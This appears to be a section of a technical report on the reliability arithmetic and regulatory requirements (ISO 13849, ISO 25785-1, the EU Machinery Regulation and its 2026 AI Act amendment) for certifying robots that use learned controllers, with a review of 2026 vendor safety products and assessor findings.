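ISO 13849 grades safety functions into five performance levels by how often they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves people without the protection, as when a relay sticks and can't cut the power. ISO 10218 requires level d for many of the safety functions on a typical industrial robot.

The table shows how long one robot would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate each level at 95% confidence. These times follow from the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound for rollouts. If dangerous failures occur at a rate r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which is 5% when T = ln(20)/r.

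| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| c | 3 in a million | 114 years |
| d | 1 in a million | 342 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 3,420 years |

Demonstrating level d by testing takes about three million hours, so engineers instead calculate the failure rate from data on the components and how they are connected. Suppose either of two channels can cut the motor power on its own, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the system checks both every eight hours. Both channels will fail independently between two checks only about once in a billion hours. If 2% of the faults disable both channels at once, perhaps because they overheat together, these shared faults occur once in five million hours. The pair therefore reaches level d, and shared faults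 account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

This calculation covers hardware that breaks at random. A programming mistake is present in every copy from the first day, and ISO 13849 assigns no failure rate to it. Engineers are expected to prevent such mistakes by following rules for writing, reviewing and testing the software. A trained network fits neither category well because its errors do not come from worn parts and nobody can review its weights line by line.

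Duplicating a network may not help much. If two networks each miss 1% of people and their errors are independent, both miss 0.01% of people. But if they share a fifth of their misses because they learned from similar images, both miss 0.2%.

### Comparing the research bounds with level d

The research certificates bound failures per run, so comparing them with level d requires converting them to hourly rates. If a controller completes 1,000 five-minute runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.46% per run at 99% confidence, or about one failure in 18 hours. This rate is 55,000 times the level d limit. Majumdar and colleagues used 1,000 training environments to obtain a bound of 12.1% per five-second drive, which is equivalent to at most about 87 collisions per hour of driving.

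These rates describe different events. A learned controller fails when it drops a box or hits a cylinder, while a safety function fails when it can no longer protect people. If a working safety function prevents all harm from the controller's mistakes, an accident can happen only after the safety function fails. If the controller makes a dangerous mistake every 18 hours, the accident will follow about 18 hours later. A controller ten times as reliable would delay the accident by about a week, which helps only if somebody notices the failed safety function in that time. The safety function therefore largely determines the accident rate, and a statistical certificate for the controller mainly predicts how often the robot will stop or need help.

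A learned controller that has to provide the protection itself would need much stronger evidence. There are several ways to get closer to level d:

- A proof can cover every run within its assumptions, so it requires no testing hours for the controller's logic. The designer still has to add up the failure rates of the sensor, processor and brakes, and justify assumptions such as the smallest friction.
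- A fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock accumulates three million hours in 125 days. A single dangerous failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and a change of controller restarts the count. The people near these robots also need some other protection in the meantime.
- At the speed of Majumdar and colleagues' simulator, one processor could simulate three million hours of driving in about 250 days. But level d corresponds to roughly one failure in 700 million five-second drives. If the simulator's distribution of drives differed from the real one by just one in a million, the worst-case failure rate would be about 720 times the limit.

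The proof is the most realistic of these for a small limiter, because the designer can describe its inputs and physics. None of them is close to practical yet for a controller that works from camera images, so the sensible choice is to keep that controller outside the safety function.

### Robots that need power to stay upright

Cutting the power stops a robot arm that has brakes, but a two-legged robot falls and may land on the person who pressed the emergency stop. Its balance controller, which is often learned, has to keep working during the stop, so the safety claim must cover it.

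Existing standards do not deal well with balancing robots that move around industrial sites. According to a proposal for a new standard circulated by the MTA, a British manufacturing association, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, which is an early stage of review. It covers only workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, so a humanoid in a home or a hospital ward would need a different standard. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), work began in July 2025 on a three-year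 timetable. Novanta, a supplier that belongs to the working group, says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. That could leave room for a mathematical proof of stability, although a designer would have to show that the proof holds on a real floor and when the robot is pushed.

Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a September buyers' guide that reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, none of them yet published. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to produce those standards by 2028. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, by 周 and 张 (2026), reports that on December 2 China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety.

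### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, new machinery sold in the European Union has to comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers of most machines may assess their own products. Third-party assessment is compulsory for six categories, two of which involve machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions
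- machinery with such systems built in, if nobody has sold those systems separately. Here the compulsory assessment covers only the built-in systems, not the whole machine.

The assessor must be a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work. It can examine the design and a specimen, assess the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each machine. These two categories need outside assessment even if the manufacturer follows a published standard. For some other safety equipment, such as devices that detect people, the manufacturer can avoid outside assessment by following European standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

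How the rules treat a frozen controller therefore depends first on what it does. If it only moves parcels and a conventional limiter protects people, it does not ensure a safety function and does not trigger compulsory assessment, though the manufacturer must still show that the complete robot is safe. If the frozen network detects people or decides when to brake, it does ensure a safety function, and the manufacturer has to decide whether its behaviour is "self-evolving".

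The regulation does not define that term. In ordinary language, a network that no longer learns does not evolve, but Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the evolution happened during training, so most machine-learning components with a safety role would be covered. This is not an official interpretation, but a manufacturer would be unwise to plan on assessing a learned safety function without a third party. Drawing the network from a fixed policy family does not change its legal category under either reading.

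A fixed family could still help with the substance of the assessment. The European Union's rules require the manufacturer to consider possible hazards from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour. A guarantee by construction holds for every controller in the family that this evolution can produce. The manufacturer must also prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules during learning if this could create a hazard. A limiter that learning cannot alter is a direct way to do this for the hazards it covers.

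For self-evolving machines with varying levels of autonomy, the control system must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". A reachable-set proof or a suitable last layer could support the movement requirement. A statistical bound of 1% would be hard to reconcile with the wording, because such a bound permits exceptions. The rules allow for the possibility that current technology may be unable to meet every objective, in which case the manufacturer must come as close as possible. The task requirement is harder to support, because a robot can do the wrong job without leaving its permitted space.

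Some requirements apply to any type of controller. For instance, nothing the machine holds may fall or be thrown out. A speed limiter cannot ensure this if a learned controller sets the grip force, so the designer needs another measure, such as a gripper that locks. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely, and the manufacturer must protect critical software and data against corruption. If a safety limit depends on the numbers that convert a network's outputs into physical commands, those numbers are critical data.

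### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems would have applied directly to some robots. Instead, the European Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, accuracy, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Intertek, a company that tests and assesses products, stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the Machinery Regulation's start date of January 2027 has not moved.

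The amendment also clarifies the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for automation or convenience. That favours the usual design, in which the learned controller performs the task and something else provides the protection. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, even if they have no safety function. This could include a humanoid's balance controller or the controller of a robot that carries heavy loads above people.

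### What companies and assessors offer

In June, NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics, a safety system for robots that use AI. It combines a computer called IGX Thor, safety software called Halos OS, and an inspection laboratory. As in the usual design, safety functions can run in isolation from the AI software, according to NVIDIA's technical account. They can use a separate processor, with its own power supply and clock, within the computer.

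In one application that departs from this, external cameras and AI software watch a loading area while a driverless forklift fills a trailer. The forklift's own sensors often mistake the trailer walls for obstacles and stop it. When the cameras detect no workers in the area, a simple program on the isolated processor temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard protection. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, poor lighting and other unfamiliar conditions, and the program restores the protection if the monitor detects any.

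The program that makes the decision is simple, but it relies on a learned detector. Suppose a worker enters the area once an hour while the protection is off, and the system misses one entry in 10,000. Unprotected entries then occur 100 times as often as level d allows for dangerous failures. To show at 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one entry in a million, the designer would need about three million independent test entries without a miss. The monitor can reduce the risk only if it recognises the conditions in which the detector fails.

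The table separates what companies announced in 2026 from what outside assessors had done by the time of each announcement. The information about the assessors also comes from company announcements and press reports.

| Product | Company's description | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| IGX Thor and Halos OS | A complete safety system for AI-driven robots | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting them for readiness for certification. TÜV SÜD had inspected the chip and core software against a standard for cars. |
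| Forklift application | Higher throughput and more reliable protection | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept. |
| Digit, a humanoid from Agility | Will use parts of Halos to detect people | Final certification was still to come. |
| AGIBOT A3 Ultra, a humanoid | Ready for international markets | TÜV Rheinland had issued certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety. |

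The AGIBOT certificates reported in China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) are findings about a finished product. Functional safety concerns whether protective functions work reliably, so a functional safety certificate does not necessarily bound what a learned controller will do. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that in September Agility unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people, but this is a design goal rather than an assessor's finding.

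A US board has accredited NVIDIA's laboratory as an inspection body. The laboratory checks whether customers have built NVIDIA's safety products into their robots correctly and issues an inspection certificate, which the customer then takes to an independent certifier. The accreditation is evidence that the laboratory is competent, but NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) calls the scheme "a platform play". The independent certifier's report on the complete robot would be much stronger evidence.

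### What an acceptable certificate would contain

As far as public documents show, no standards body or assessor has accepted a bound on a learned policy family as sufficient evidence for a robot's safety function. EU law does not rule out such evidence, because a manufacturer can take a design that departs from the standards to a notified body. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are preparing a specification on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

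Consider a hospital robot whose learned controller drives it through the corridors, followed by a limiter that applies Mitsch and colleagues' distance rule. To support a level d claim for the limiter, the manufacturer would probably have to supply:

- the hazard and the limit in physical units, such as no contact with a person while the robot is moving
- the exact family or controller covered, with the software version, command rate and conversion numbers
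- the conditions assumed, including the fastest person, the most slippery floor, the heaviest load and foreseeable misuse
- the proof, preferably in a form that a separate program can check, and evidence that the installed software matches it
- measurements of the real robot's braking, reaction time and sensor errors
- the failure rates of the hardware, including faults that disable several parts at once
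- a list of changes that leave the certificate valid and changes that require a new assessment.

If the person sensor fails dangerously twice in ten million hours, the processor once and the brakes three times, the total is six dangerous failures in ten million hours, which is within level d. The proof supports the separate claim that the limiter's logic is correct, and does not reduce this failure rate. It would remain valid if the manufacturer retrained the driving network, but the manufacturer would still have to check whether the new network creates hazards that the limiter does not cover, such as stopping in front of a fire exit.
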